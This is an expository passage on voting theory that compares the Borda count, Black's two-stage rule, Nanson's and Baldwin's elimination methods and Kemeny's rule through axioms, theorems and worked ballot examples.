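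Their first condition, pairwise compensation, concerns two voters who disagree about x and y and both rank at least one alternative between them. If the voter who prefers x lowers it by one place and the voter who prefers y raises x by one place, and neither moves x past y, the collective ranking of x and y must not change.

In their five-voter example, where x and w tied for first place, three voters prefer y to x.

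| Voter | Original ballot | After the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w>y>z>x>v | w>y>x>z>v |
| 2 | x>w>z>v>y | w>x>z>v>y |
| 3 | y>v>x>w>z | y>x>v>w>z |
| 4 | x>z>y>w>v | z>x>y>w>v |
| 5 | w>y>x>z>v | w>y>x>z>v |

First, x moves above z on ballot 1 and below w on ballot 2. Then x moves above v on ballot 3 and below z on ballot 4. Each pair of swaps removes one alternative from between x and y among the voters who prefer x, and one among those who prefer y. The number in between falls from four to two for the first group and from two to zero for the second.

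No further compensation is possible, because everyone who prefers y now ranks x directly below it. The second condition, quasi-majoritarianism, covers such cases. It defines each side's strength as its number of votes plus the number of alternatives its voters rank between x and y. Here x has 2 + 2 = 4 and y has 3 + 0 = 3, so x must rank above y. The original Borda totals give the same order, with 13 points for x and 12 for y.

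For any profile, such swaps eventually leave at least one side with nothing in between, so the two conditions settle every pair. But the second condition already contains much of the Borda count, because it gives one alternative in between the same weight as one vote. Young's conditions include no such equivalence.

If the result must always be a ranking, however, the rate must be one vote for each alternative in between. Suppose it were λ votes instead. On the ballots A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, A would have two votes against B, and B would have 1 + λ. A would lead B by 1 − λ, and B would lead C and C would lead A by the same margin. Unless λ = 1, the three alternatives would form a cycle instead of a ranking.

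### Maskin's version of Arrow's condition

The most disputed condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of x and y to depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. The Borda count violates it. In the earlier example with 45 ballots x>z>y and 55 ballots y>x>z, x finishes ahead of y. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, y leads x by 155 points to 145, although every voter still has the same preference between x and y.

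Maskin accepts the usual reason for Arrow's condition, preventing spoilers, but argues that a weaker condition is enough. In an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 25 per cent Rubio>Kasich>Trump and 35 per cent Kasich>Trump>Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If Rubio's supporters instead ranked Kasich>Trump>Rubio, Kasich would win with 60 per cent. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first places from Kasich, but no voter ranks him between Kasich and Trump in either case.

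Maskin's modified independence condition therefore allows the collective ranking of x and y to depend on how many alternatives voters place between them. If each voter's order of x and y and the number of alternatives between them are the same in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y must also be the same in both. This forbids the reversal between Trump and Kasich but allows the one between x and y, where z moves out from between them.

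The theorem is about rules that turn strict ballots into a collective ranking, possibly with ties. Maskin assumes a continuum of voters, so only the share of voters who cast each ballot matters. Besides modified independence, the conditions are as follows.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every profile.
- Anonymity and neutrality: the rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.
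- Positive responsiveness: suppose some voters switch from preferring y to preferring x, while the others change nothing except perhaps to move x up or y down. Then x must not fall relative to y. If the two were tied and a positive share of voters switched, x must come out ahead.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, the alternative at the top of it must also be the only one at the top when the groups vote together.
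- Continuity: if x is never behind y along a sequence of profiles, it is not behind y in the profile that they approach.

Maskin proves that a continuous rule satisfies the other six conditions if and only if it is the Borda count. He conjectures that the theorem extends to ballots with ties, where tied alternatives would split their points equally. He reports that Kim proved this for three alternatives in 2023.

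Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's condition. Instant runoff satisfies ranking consistency, for example, because if every group eliminates the candidates in the same order, the combined electorate does too. Copeland's rule and many other methods that always elect the Condorcet winner also satisfy it. Maskin concludes that modified independence is the condition that distinguishes the Borda count from other standard voting rules.

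An example with three ballots shows how modified independence conflicts with majority rule. If the ballots are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, anonymity and neutrality require all three alternatives to tie. If the third voter then moves C from top to bottom, her ballot becomes A>B>C. A is still directly above B, so modified independence requires A and B to remain tied. But A now beats both B and C by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. A rule that ranks the Condorcet winner alone at the top therefore violates modified independence, anonymity or neutrality.

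Two of the same three ballots put A one place above B, and the third puts B two places above A. Since A and B tie, one preference of two places offsets two preferences of one place. Maskin's conditions together imply this comparison between voters, though no such comparison appears in any of them.

### Three alternatives and four

With three alternatives, ranking consistency is necessary. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a rule other than the Borda count that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, which requires x to rank above y if every voter prefers x to y.

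The rule divides the six possible rankings of A, B and C into two families. One contains A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and the other contains their reverses. Each ballot's Borda points are multiplied by a weight, which is 2 plus the share of all voters whose ballots are in the same family. Ballots in the larger family therefore count for slightly more.

This uses only information that modified independence allows, because with three alternatives the gap between A and B determines a ballot's family, and therefore its weight. A ballot from the first family puts A either one place above B or two places below it. A ballot from the second puts A either two places above B or one place below it.

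Gendler's example has 31 voters. Its gaps are consistent with, for instance, 19 ballots A>B>C, 8 ballots B>C>A and 4 ballots B>A>C. B wins the Borda count by 43 points to 42. Under the new rule, each of the 27 ballots in the first two groups has a weight of 2 + 27/31 = 89/31, and each of the other 4 has a weight of 2 + 4/31 = 66/31. A leads B by 19 − 16 = 3 points on the 27 ballots and trails by 4 points on the other 4. A's weighted lead is (3 × 89 − 4 × 66)/31 = 3/31, so A ranks above B.

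This rule shows that Maskin's theorem for three alternatives needs a condition about combining groups. Few people would want to use the rule, since it is hard to see why votes in the larger family should count for more. Maskin uses a rule of the same kind, also by Gendler, to show that ranking consistency is not redundant.

No such rules exist with four or more alternatives. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2025) uses the fact that a collective ranking must be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The eight ballots below illustrate the method. Each number is how many places the first alternative ranks above the second.

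| Ballots | A above B | B above C | A above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × A>D>C>B | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 × B>A>D>C | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 1 × C>A>B>D | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 × B>C>A>D | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 × B>D>C>A | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 × C>A>D>B | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 × A>C>B>D | +2 | −1 | +1 |

For every voter who puts A some number of places above B, another puts A the same number of places below B, so A and B must tie by modified independence, anonymity and neutrality. B and C must tie for the same reason. A and C must therefore tie too, although their gaps do not pair up in this way. A is two places above C on two ballots, one place above on one and one place below on five. Modified independence and anonymity then imply that A and C tie on any eight ballots over four alternatives with these gaps, as they do under Borda.

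With three alternatives, Gendler's rule breaks this tie. Seven of the eight ballots would belong to one family, each with a weight of 23/8, and the other ballot would have a weight of 17/8. A trails C by 5 − 4 = 1 point on the seven ballots and leads by 1 point on the other, so C wins by 23/8 − 17/8 = 6/8. The argument above does not apply here because it uses gaps of three places, and three alternatives allow gaps of at most two.

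Gendler proves that only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality for any finite electorate and more than three alternatives: the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that always ties everything. Bubboloni and Gori found the same three when they dropped faithfulness from Young's conditions. The Pareto principle excludes all but the Borda count.

For an infinite electorate, Gendler needs either the Pareto principle or positive responsiveness to exclude some further rules, which exist only if one assumes the axiom of choice. Such a rule might rank x above y when x leads y by an average of 1 point, but below y when x leads by an average of √2 points.

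With four or more alternatives, Maskin's theorem therefore does not need ranking consistency, continuity or a continuum of voters. Majoritarians can avoid the conclusion of Young's theorem by rejecting consistency, but Gendler's theorem has no condition about combining groups of voters. If they want a complete ranking for every profile and equal treatment of voters and alternatives, they have to reject modified independence.

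### Do gaps between ranks measure intensity?

Maskin defends modified independence by arguing that when a voter ranks another alternative between x and y, this suggests a stronger preference between them. He would rather infer the strength of voters' preferences from their rankings than ask them about it. Offering someone a choice between x and y tests which she prefers, but there is no similar test for how much she prefers it. If asked, voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two alternatives.

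The objection is that the number of alternatives between x and y depends on which others are on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C>D, two rank B>C>D>A and two rank C>D>A>B.

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With D | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 | C, B, A, D |
| Without D | 8 | 7 | 6 | – | A, B, C |

D comes last, and every voter prefers C to D. Yet if D withdraws, the order of the other three reverses, because C loses a point on all seven ballots, B on five and A on three. No voter has changed her opinion of A, B or C, and it is hard to believe that the strength of her preferences depends on whether D is standing.

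Maskin keeps the list of candidates fixed and treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. Arrow's condition would then forbid the reversal, but modified independence allows it because D is no longer ranked between other candidates. A defender of the Borda count can reply that D's presence provides evidence about the voters' preferences without changing them, and an estimate may reasonably change with more evidence.

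The strength of the evidence depends on where the extra alternative comes from. Maskin assumes that an outside observer has no information that distinguishes x, y and z. But in his example, with 45 ballots x>z>y and 55 ballots y>x>z, every voter ranks z directly below x. We would expect this if z were a slightly worse copy of x, such as a second candidate from the same party. The 45 voters would then rank z between x and y however mildly they preferred x to y, so the larger gap would not be evidence of a stronger preference. Without z, y wins by 55 votes to 45.

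With enough copies of its candidate on the ballot, a small minority can get that candidate elected. Suppose 10 of 100 voters prefer x to y, and x's party adds nine copies of x that everyone ranks directly below x. Those 10 voters each put x ten places above y, which gives x a lead of 100 points. The other 90 voters put y directly above x, so y gains 90 points on x, and x wins.

Maskin answers that a society usually chooses its voting rule before it knows the alternatives, so it has no reason at that stage to treat them differently. This is convincing if the list of alternatives does not depend on the rule, but less so if parties can nominate candidates once they know how the votes will be counted. If y's party also adds nine copies, all the voters put ten places between x and y, and the majority prevails again. The result then depends on which party nominates more candidates. The argument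 from intensity therefore suits a jury that ranks a fixed list of entries better than an election in which parties decide how many candidates to run.

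## What did Duncan Black propose instead, and how does it treat ties?

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise every alternative with the highest Borda total. It suits someone who wants to follow the majority but will accept Borda's points when there is no Condorcet winner. Duncan Black published the rule in 1958, ten years after he found a condition under which a Condorcet winner exists.

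### Preferences with a single peak

Black's article *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948) is about a committee that chooses among motions lying along a line, such as tax rates from low to high. Each member likes a motion less the further it lies from her favourite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked, because a graph of them has one peak. In the passage that *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces, Black takes an odd number n of members and numbers their favourites in order along the line, so the median favourite is number (n + 1)/2.

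Black proved that the median favourite beats every other motion. At least (n + 1)/2 members, a majority, have their favourite at the median or to the left of it. Their preferences fall from the median to any motion on its right, so they vote for the median over that motion. The same argument works for motions on the left. The median favourite is therefore a Condorcet winner, and as Vlek points out in *Duncan Black*, there can be only one.

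Even with single-peaked preferences, the Borda winner can differ from the median favourite. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C and two rank B>C>A. These preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives lie in the order A, B, C. A is the favourite of three of the five voters, so A is the median, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

A balanced cycle such as A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B cannot be single-peaked along any line. The alternative in the middle of the line never comes last on a single-peaked ballot, but in the cycle each of the three comes last once.

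Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one respect. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is still unbeatable, but only if a rival needs a 64 per cent majority to defeat it.

### From the average place to a rule in two stages

The next year, in *The Theory of Elections in Single-Member Constituencies*, Black (1949) asked which candidate ought to win if we know only how the electors rank the candidates. He answered that it is the one who "on the whole or on the average, stands highest" in the electors' preferences. He admitted that this moves from what is to what ought to be. He also thought that if the electors had cast only single votes, we would have to choose the plurality winner, since we would know nothing else.

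A footnote adds that one kind of average may be better than another in some circumstances. On the five ballots, the choice changes which alternative ranks higher. B ranks higher by mean position (1.6 to A's 1.8), as it does under the Borda count, but A ranks higher by median position (first to B's second).

Black developed his theory with no direct knowledge of Borda's or Condorcet's work until the 1949 article was nearly finished. In the preface to *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (published in 1958 and again in 1987), he recalls that an earlier version of its first part failed to find a publisher in 1947. At that time he "did not even know that it had a history". The second part of the book is a history of the subject.

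Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, cites page 66 of the book for the two-stage rule. Black also considered other procedures for when there is no Condorcet winner. He thought the spirit of Condorcet's own analysis pointed to one that Felsenthal interprets as choosing the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. The French scholar Pierre Daunou had proposed an earlier two-stage rule in 1803. As Barberà and Bossert describe it, Daunou first looked for a Condorcet winner. If there was none, he excluded any candidate who lost to all the others and took a plurality vote among the rest.

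Barberà and Bossert report that Black later made a case for the Borda count itself, in *Partial justification of the Borda count* (1976), by examining some of its characteristics. They cite the article as a sign that even a writer who gave priority to Condorcet's principle saw merit in Borda's.

How often the second stage matters depends on the electorate. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, it never matters. Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, Brams and Fishburn give the probability of a Condorcet winner among three alternatives as 17/18 for three voters and about 91 per cent for a very large electorate. For four alternatives and an odd number of voters, they double the probability for three and subtract 1, which gives 82 per cent in a large electorate. Black's rule would therefore use the points in roughly one large election in eleven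 with three alternatives and one in six with four.

### Which ties does the rule break?

If two voters rank the alternatives A>B>C and one ranks them B>C>A, A and B tie under the Borda count. Black's rule elects A alone, because A beats B and C each by two votes to one.

Black's rule can also choose an alternative that isn't among those tied for first place in the Borda count. Suppose three voters rank A>B>C>D, three A>C>B>D, two B>C>D>A and two C>B>D>A. B and C tie for first place in the Borda count with 19 points each. A has 18, but six of the ten voters rank it first, so A wins under Black's rule.

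Black's rule never breaks a complete tie in Borda points. A Condorcet winner would have an above-average total, so there is none when all totals are equal. The rule then uses the points and returns every alternative.

Ties for first place that leave out at least one alternative fall between these cases. With three alternatives, whether Black's rule breaks such a tie depends on the cyclic part of the majority margins. Suppose A and B tie for first, each with a centred Borda score of s, and A beats B by c votes. This margin is entirely cyclic, because A and B have equal scores. A's margin over C is then s − c, so A is the Condorcet winner if c is smaller than s. If c is larger, C beats A and the majorities form a cycle.

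With an odd number of voters, s is even and c is odd, so the smallest case in which the tie survives has s = 2 and c = 3. This case has nine voters: four A>B>C, three B>C>A and two C>A>B. A and B have 10 points each and C has 7. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Black's rule elects both A and B, despite A's two-to-one majority over B. With three alternatives and three, five or seven voters, the rule breaks every two-way Borda tie for first.

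In a large electorate under impartial culture, c and s are roughly normal and independent. The variance of c is n/9, and the variance of s, given the tie, is 2n/3. The probability that c is smaller in absolute value than s is (2/π) × arctan √6, or about 75 per cent. Black's rule therefore settles about three quarters of the two-way Borda ties for first place, reducing the chance of a tie for first from about 0.42/√n to about 0.10/√n.

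A Condorcet winner must beat every rival, so a single tied head-to-head contest can leave no Condorcet winner, in which case Black's method uses the Borda points. Suppose four voters rank six alternatives as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A>B>C>D>E>F |
| 1 | B>C>D>E>F>A |
| 1 | C>D>E>F>B>A |

B ties with A by 2 votes to 2 and beats each of the other four, including C, by 3 to 1. Because of the tie there is no Condorcet winner, and C wins on points, with 15 to B's 14 and A's 10. These preferences are single-peaked along the line from A to F, so Black's median theorem does not rule out this result for a committee with an even number of voters. Brams and Fishburn state the general form of the theorem, in which the unbeaten alternatives for an even number of voters are those from one of the two middle favourites to the other. Here these are A and B.

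Electing any unbeaten alternatives before turning to the points could avoid such results. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, define a Condorcet alternative in this wider way, so under their definition the first stage would elect A and B together.

### Three of Young's conditions hold and one fails

Black's rule is neutral, because renaming the alternatives renames both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winners. It is faithful, because a lone voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. It also satisfies cancellation, because if every margin is zero, no alternative beats another and all the Borda totals are equal, so all the alternatives win. The rule meets the stronger version of cancellation that Copeland's rule violates, since all the alternatives win whenever their Borda totals are equal.

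By Young's theorem, then, it must violate consistency. The five ballots from before show how.

| Group | Ballots | Borda totals for A, B, C | Winners under Black's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 3 A>B>C, 2 B>C>A | 6, 7, 2 | A |
| Next three | A>B>C, B>C>A, C>A>B | 3, 3, 3 | A, B, C |
| All eight | 4 A>B>C, 3 B>C>A, 1 C>A>B | 9, 10, 5 | B |

A is the only winner that the two groups share, so consistency requires A to win alone. But two of the three new voters prefer C to A, which turns A's 3–2 lead over C into a 4–4 tie. A is then no longer a Condorcet winner, and B wins on points.

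With Young and Levenglick's wider definition, the unbeaten A would still win among the eight voters. But the problem returns if three more voters cast ballots forming the same cycle. C then beats A by 6 votes to 5, no alternative is unbeaten, and B wins with 13 points to A's 12 and C's 8.

Replacing the Borda count with another second stage would not help either, by Young and Levenglick's theorem about consistency and Condorcet winners. Their proof is due to Bengt Hansson, and a variant of it works for any rule that treats voters alike and always elects the Condorcet winner. Take a profile with an odd number n of voters and no Condorcet winner, and suppose the rule elects x, perhaps with others. Some rival y must beat x, say by k votes. Now form a second group in which n + k voters rank x first and y second, n voters rank y first and x second, and everyone ranks the rest below. In this group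 x is the Condorcet winner and wins alone.

Finally, we combine the second group with two copies of the first. In the copies y leads x by 2k votes, and in the second group x leads y by k, so y leads by k overall. y also beats every other alternative, because the 2n + k voters of the second group outnumber the 2n in the copies. So y is the Condorcet winner and must win alone, although x won in every group.

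In the three-ballot cycle, C beats A by one vote, so let x be A and y be C. The second group then has four ballots A>C>B and three C>A>B. With two copies of the cycle, there are thirteen voters. C beats A by 7 to 6 and B by 9 to 4, so it wins under Black's rule. The Borda count elects A with 17 points to C's 16 and B's 6.

### Which side has the better case?

Brams and Fishburn call violations of consistency the multiple-districts paradox, in which a candidate wins in every district but loses the election. If an alternative is the Condorcet winner in each of two districts, its margins add up and it is also the Condorcet winner overall. Under Black's rule, the paradox therefore requires at least one district without a Condorcet winner.

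The majoritarian has a good answer in the case of the thirteen ballots. The six voters in the two cycles elect A only as part of a tie among all the alternatives, and four of them prefer C to A. Of all thirteen voters, seven prefer C to A. Electing A because it was among both groups' winners would overrule that majority on the basis of what was hardly an agreement. Someone who thinks a balanced cycle should count for nothing will disagree, but that is the dispute between Saari and Risse again, and consistency only restates one side of it.

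The result with eight ballots is harder to defend. When the three new voters arrive, A's majority over B grows from 3–2 to 5–3, but the winner changes from A to B. A supporter of the Borda count would have elected B both times. A majoritarian has no reason to drop A for B, which A now beats by a larger margin. The winner changes only because Black's rule switches to the Borda count when A fails to beat C, and neither principle justifies that switch. The fault therefore lies in how Black's rule combines the two principles, and other ways of combining them avoid it on these ballots.

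The same switch lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one voter ranks A>B>C, two B>C>A and two C>A>B. The majorities form a cycle, so the Borda count decides, and C wins with 6 points to B's 5 and A's 4. If the first voter moves B above A, B beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2 and wins without the Borda count, giving her her second choice instead of her last. Under the Borda count alone, the same move would only have tied B with C at 6 points.

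*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures such opportunities by counting how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would match the benefit of a lie. For the Borda count, this number grows with the number of alternatives but not with the number of voters, n. For Black's rule it can reach n − 1, at least with four or more alternatives and an odd number of voters, which is the maximum for any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. In the worst case, one insincere ballot makes an alternative the Condorcet winner, while even with n − 2 additional honest ballots there would be no Condorcet winner and the points would decide the election.

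Black set insincere voting aside in 1949. He argued that if all electors were equally clever, the majority candidate would win anyway, because its supporters outnumber those of any rival. His reply is fair when there is a majority candidate, but the five-voter example has none until a voter misreports their preferences.

### Is the rule ad hoc?

Young and Levenglick call Black's proposal "somewhat ad hoc" and object that it avoids the fundamental question of what properties an election method should have and which methods, if any, have them. Young had answered that question for the Borda count, but for decades nobody did so for Black's rule.

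In 2025, Barberà and Bossert published what they believe is the first characterisation of Black's rule. It covers collective rankings and builds on their two conditions for the Borda count: pairwise compensation, which allows offsetting swaps on two ballots, and quasi-majoritarianism, which determines the result once no such swaps are left. They require both conditions only when there is no Condorcet winner, and add that a Condorcet winner must be ranked alone at the top.

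This is not enough, because the swaps can create a Condorcet winner. In the five-voter example from the previous section, x and w tie with 13 points. The majorities form a cycle in which x beats w, w beats y and y beats x, so Black's rule elects both x and w. After the first pair of swaps, w is above x on three ballots and beats every other alternative. The comparison between x and y then can't proceed as it does for the Borda count.

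A fourth condition solves this. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner, and new candidates join whom every voter ranks above all the old ones. If there is still no Condorcet winner, the collective order of the old candidates must not change. For five voters, one can add five new candidates and rotate their order from ballot to ballot, so that each takes each of the top five places once and loses to another new candidate by 4 votes to 1. Every old candidate loses to all the new ones, so swaps further down the ballots cannot produce a Condorcet winner and can continue until they give the Borda order.

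The four conditions hold exactly for rankings that put a Condorcet winner alone at the top and follow the Borda totals when there is none. The conditions don't determine the order of the alternatives below a Condorcet winner, but all rankings that meet them have the same winners as Black's rule.

This meets the complaint only in part. The conditions do identify what is distinctive about the rule, but three of them apply only when there is no Condorcet winner and the other only when there is one, so the division into two cases is already in the assumptions. The fourth condition also shows why the division is awkward. With three ballots A>B>C and two B>C>A, A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose five new candidates are added above A, B and C on every ballot, in an order that rotates from one ballot to the next. No voter has changed her mind about the old three, but A is no longer a Condorcet winner,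 and B now ranks above A by 7 points to 6. If such newcomers should not matter when there is no Condorcet winner, it is hard to see why they may reverse A and B when there is one.

### A winner that three others beat

Electowiki's *Black's method* gives an example in which the second stage goes against the purpose of the first. Three voters rank the eight alternatives A, B, C, X and D1 to D4. The first voter starts with A then B, the second with B then C, and the third with C then A. All three put X third, D1 to D4 fourth to seventh in numerical order, and the remaining one of A, B and C last.

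A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. A, B and C each get 7 + 6 + 0 = 13 points. X is third on every ballot and gets 15, so Black's rule elects X, even though A, B and C each beat X by two votes to one.

X wins because of D1, D2, D3 and D4, which every voter ranks below it. Each of these alternatives adds three points to X's score, one per ballot, but only two points each to the scores of A, B and C. With d such alternatives, X has 3d + 3 points and A, B and C have 2d + 5 each. X wins if d is at least 3, and all four tie if d = 2.

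The result violates what Felsenthal calls Smith's Condorcet principle. Under that principle, if the candidates fall into two groups and each member of the first beats each member of the second, no member of the second should win unless the whole first group does. A supporter of the Borda count can welcome X as a compromise, since each of its rivals for first place is some voter's last choice. That defence is weaker for someone who adopts Black's rule, because if C withdrew, A would beat all the others and the rule would elect A, however good a compromise X was. It is odd to reject X because a majority prefers A, and then to elect X because majorities prefer B and C to X as well.

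A simple fix is to apply the Borda count only within the smallest group whose members beat every alternative outside it. Here that group is A, B and C, and all three tie when the ballots are reduced to them.

### Counting again after each exclusion

Nanson's method reaches the same result without a search for such a group. It repeats the Borda count, each time excluding every alternative whose total is not above the average. In 1926, J. M. Baldwin proposed a version that excludes only the alternatives with the lowest total in each round. On the eight-alternative ballots, Baldwin's rule proceeds as follows.

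| Alternatives left | A, B and C | X | Excluded next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 each | 15 | D4 (3 points) |
| 7 | 11 each | 12 | D3 (3 points) |
| 6 | 9 each | 9 | D2 (3 points) |
| 5 | 7 each | 6 | D1 (3 points) |
| 4 | 5 each | 3 | X (3 points) |
| 3 | 3 each | – | None |

X loses its lead as the alternatives that lead depended on are excluded. More generally, Nanson's argument about groups shows that if every member of a group beats every outsider, some member has an above-average score as long as any outsider remains. Neither method can therefore exclude the whole group before it has excluded all the outsiders. A Condorcet winner is such a group with one member, so both methods elect it.

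The two methods can produce different winners. Suppose two voters rank A>B>C, two B>C>A and one C>A>B. B has 6 points, A has 5 and C has 4, and the average is 5. Nanson's method excludes A and C, so B wins. Baldwin's excludes only C, and A then beats B by 3 votes to 2. Goto and Nakada also consider a "strict" Nanson rule, which excludes only alternatives below the average, so A wins here as it does under Baldwin's method.

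None of these rules satisfies consistency, and Goto and Nakada show why with the eighteen-voter example discussed earlier. Twelve voters, whose combined rankings give every alternative the same Borda total, join six others. C is eliminated first with or without the twelve, but once C is gone, their preferences between A and B reverse the result.

Goto and Nakada therefore apply Young's idea one round at a time. They keep neutrality and cancellation and replace the other two conditions with weaker ones.

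- Consistency applies only to the alternatives in last place, which are the next to go. If two groups would exclude the same alternatives, the combined electorate excludes exactly those. An alternative that both would exclude stays excluded, and a group that ties everything has no influence on the round.
- Faithfulness requires only that a lone voter's favourite survive the first round.

A further condition requires the rule to rank the survivors in the same order as when it is applied again to them alone. Goto and Nakada prove that every rule that meets these conditions excludes alternatives in rounds by their Borda scores and never excludes one with an above-average score. Such a rule therefore always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, although none of the conditions refers to it. This answers the charge of being ad hoc better than the characterisation of Black's rule does,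 because agreement with the majority is derived rather than assumed.

Only Baldwin's rule remains if the consistency condition is strengthened to require that, whenever two groups share some last-placed alternatives, exactly those alternatives come last in the combined electorate. Goto and Nakada (2026) prove this in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, using the stronger version of cancellation and no linear algebra.

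Goto and Nakada mention that these methods were used in elections at the University of Melbourne and in municipal elections in Marquette, Michigan. Marquette eventually repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was complex.

### Kemeny's rule

In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed the method that Risse defends against Saari, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most of the voters' pairwise preferences. On the eight ballots from the consistency example, A>B>C agrees with 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 preferences, and no other ranking agrees with more than 14. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first, while Black's elects B.

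Young and Levenglick show that Kemeny's rule keeps a form of consistency. If two groups have one or more best rankings in common, exactly those rankings are best for the combined electorate. This holds for the same reason as for the Borda count, because a ranking's agreements in the two groups add up. In the example, A>B>C is the only best ranking for the first five voters and one of three best rankings for the three voters in the cycle, so it is the only best ranking for all eight.

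This does not contradict the result that consistency and Condorcet's principle are incompatible, because that result is about winners. Two groups can agree on the winner but rank the other alternatives differently. In the thirteen-voter example, the best rankings for the cycles are A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and the best ranking for the other seven voters is A>C>B. Both groups have A among their winners, but they share no ranking, so the condition does not determine the combined ranking, which is C>A>B.

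Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral and consistent method of this kind that also follows the majority on neighbouring alternatives. If a majority prefers x to y, no best ranking puts y immediately above x. If x and y tie and are neighbours in a best ranking, swapping them gives another best ranking. In the eight-alternative example, this condition keeps A, B and C above X and the D's, because otherwise some outsider would stand immediately above a member of the cycle that beats it.

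The table compares the winners on the profiles used in this section. For Kemeny's rule, it lists every alternative that comes first in some best ranking.

| Ballots | Borda | Black | Nanson | Baldwin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A>B>C, 1 B>C>A | A, B | A | A | A | A |
| 4 A>B>C, 3 B>C>A, 2 C>A>B | A, B | A, B | A | A | A |
| 4 A>B>C, 3 B>C>A, 1 C>A>B | B | B | A | A | A |
| 2 A>B>C, 2 B>C>A, 1 C>A>B | B | B | B | A | A, B |
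| Eight alternatives | X | X | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Felsenthal compares seventeen methods by the paradoxes they allow and by how practical they are, and prefers Kemeny's and Copeland's. Kemeny's rule is laborious to apply by hand because it may require comparing all m! rankings of m alternatives, or 40,320 rankings for eight alternatives. Black's rule needs only the table of head-to-head votes, where each row adds up to an alternative's Borda total.
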